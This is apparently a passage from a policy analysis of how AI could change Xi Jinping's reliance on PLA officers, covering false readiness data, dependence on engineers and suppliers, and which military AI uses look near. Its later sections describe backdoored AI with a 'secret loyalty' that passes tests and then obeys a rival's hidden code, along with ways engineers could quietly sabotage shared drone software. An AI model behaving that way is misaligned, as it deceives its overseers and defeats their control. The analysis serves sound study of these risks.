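False reports could also cause harm after officers started reporting honestly. If engineers had trained a model on invented exercise results, it would keep producing plans that relied on units moving faster or shooting better than they can.

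This problem affects software that relies on sensors much less. A program that looks for enemy ships in satellite images may mistake a decoy for a warship, but it does not use readiness reports, and an officer's fear of Xi does not change the images. Lim is therefore mainly concerned with systems that use readiness assessments, supply data and personnel records. A chairman would need these systems most if he wanted to plan without trusting his generals.

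Better sensors could solve part of the problem. If the armoured vehicles reported engine faults directly to Beijing, the software would count 600 working vehicles whatever their commanders claimed. Wang and colleagues found Chinese researchers working on AI to predict equipment failures, and state media reported that the PLA used AI to register and monitor equipment for its 2025 parade. Sensors would help much less in judging whether a crew will keep fighting after its commander dies, or whether the navy and air force can work together.

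Some of Lim's evidence that false reporting is a problem comes from the party. At the end of 2025 the commission issued disciplinary rules that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The PLA Daily used the Chinese term for data fabrication in six articles in 2025 and in 24 in the first half of 2026. The rise could reflect a campaign against false data as well as an increase in such data.

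The newspaper also discusses the technical side of the problem. Lim found about 340 articles since 2018 that linked AI to training data or data quality, some of which warned that skewed data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets. None connected bad data to officers' fear of the purges. Lim tried several combinations of search terms, but found only articles about civilian statistics, enemy deception or technical faults. He thinks an army cannot work on a problem in its own press if it cannot name the problem there. It could still do so in classified meetings, and the new disciplinary rules suggest that the leadership takes false reporting seriously.

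Nobody has shown that false reports have misled a particular PLA system, so Lim's argument remains an inference. Human staffs also receive false reports, but an experienced general may know that a certain brigade commander always exaggerates, and discount his figures. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts now have permanent holders, and that acting officers hold nearly half. New generals will know their subordinates less well, and acting commanders who want to keep their jobs have an extra reason to send good news.

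### Depending on engineers instead

A chairman who needed fewer officers would need more technical staff to write the software, prepare its data, supply its chips and install its updates. An engineer could disable the 80 drones by letting a digital certificate expire, so that they rejected every order as unauthorised. A data manager could label warships as ferries in the training images, and a supplier could report a failed test as a success.

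These people could have more influence over a single attack than most officers do. If one pilot out of 80 refuses to fly, the other 79 can still attack, but one engineer with access to the software shared by 80 drones could ground them all, and might be able to pass it off as an accident.

Many of the people who develop military AI work outside the army. CSET examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024 and found a growing reliance on research institutions and companies from outside the traditional arms industry. In February 2026 the PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a firm with 266 employees, from military procurement for a year because it had submitted false bidding documents. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes such violations as fairly common. A company that lies to win a contract may also lie about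 how well its product works.

Bresnick found that Chinese experts were already concerned that the PLA's standards and its methods of testing and evaluation were not robust enough. When testing is weak, a dishonest supplier can get away with more, and an engineer's deliberate change is harder to tell from an ordinary fault.

Some suppliers are foreign. Probasco and colleagues found requests for advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and for language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on American hardware. A shortage of chips could slow the systems Xi hopes to use in place of officers, although an American chip designer could not veto his orders.

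Xi has also been adding technical officers. In April 2024 he presented a flag to the Information Support Force, a new PLA branch responsible for the military's networks. Wang and colleagues report that the force got its own engineering university in June 2025, where future officers study subjects such as big data and "intelligent vision". So far, the PLA's move towards AI has given the chairman another group of specialists whose work he cannot easily check.

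PLA researchers worry about hidden backdoors in AI systems, and some have developed a way to rate how vulnerable systems are. They mostly have foreign enemies in mind, but someone who helped build a system could hide a backdoor more easily than an outsider. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of AI with a "secret loyalty", which appears to serve its owner but serves someone else. The drones' software might follow Xi's orders in every test and then respond to a hidden code from a rival general.

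Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", and suggest that the PLA may assume its systems already are. If so, that assumption would be a much weaker safeguard than the PLA's safeguard for officers, whom commissars and inspectors monitor throughout their careers.

Engineers would still be less dangerous to Xi than generals in some ways. They command no troops, so they could not arrest the Standing Committee, and few people outside their field know their names. Xi could divide the work so that nobody controlled a whole system, and have rival teams check each other's code. But he would have to rely on the people who designed the checks, and he could not purge skilled engineers as freely as generals if few people could replace them.

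AI might eventually write and inspect the software, so the chairman would need fewer engineers. But he would have to trust the AI that did the inspecting, because he is not a software specialist and could hardly examine that AI himself.

CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* argues that intelligentization seeks highly centralised decision-making, which could make it vulnerable. PLA researchers also fear attacks on the computing centres and power plants that AI needs. If Xi had replaced his staff officers with one system in Beijing and an enemy cut off its electricity, he would need those officers again.

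### Which changes look near

Public evidence supports very different levels of confidence about the three uses.

| Use of AI | Reported in use or on public display | Requested or in a laboratory | Proposed in articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching officers | Facial recognition in Chinese cities, use on officers unconfirmed | Risk scores for personnel, searches of posts and phones | Little found |
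| Planning without a staff | None confirmed | Forecasting software, "Aiwu LLM+", the "AI commander" | A "command brain", automated decisions in real time |
| Acting without troops | Unmanned vehicles on parade, AI in warehouses | Attack swarms, control of more than 80 aircraft at once | Unmanned systems as the main force in combat |

Monitoring officers seems to be the use of AI closest to being put into practice, although nobody outside the PLA has confirmed that it is happening. The technology exists, the army has asked for it, and Xi clearly wants to know whom he can trust. Mistakes would also be less dangerous to Xi than in the other uses, since wrongly flagging an innocent colonel would harm the colonel, while misjudging a landing on Taiwan could lose Xi a war.

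AI that helps military staff make plans is probably close, and the PLA may already use some in secret. AI that could replace the staff seems much further off. It would need reliable reports from officers who have reason to lie, and the chairman would have to be willing to stake his position on a plan that no trusted general had checked.

Unmanned forces look much closer to carrying out a limited strike with a small crew than to fighting a war or suppressing protests without soldiers. Replacing even part of the army with machines could change Xi's position. If a handful of operators flew the 80 drones and software searched their messages every day, Xi would still depend on them and on the engineers behind them, but each operator would know how easily he could be caught.
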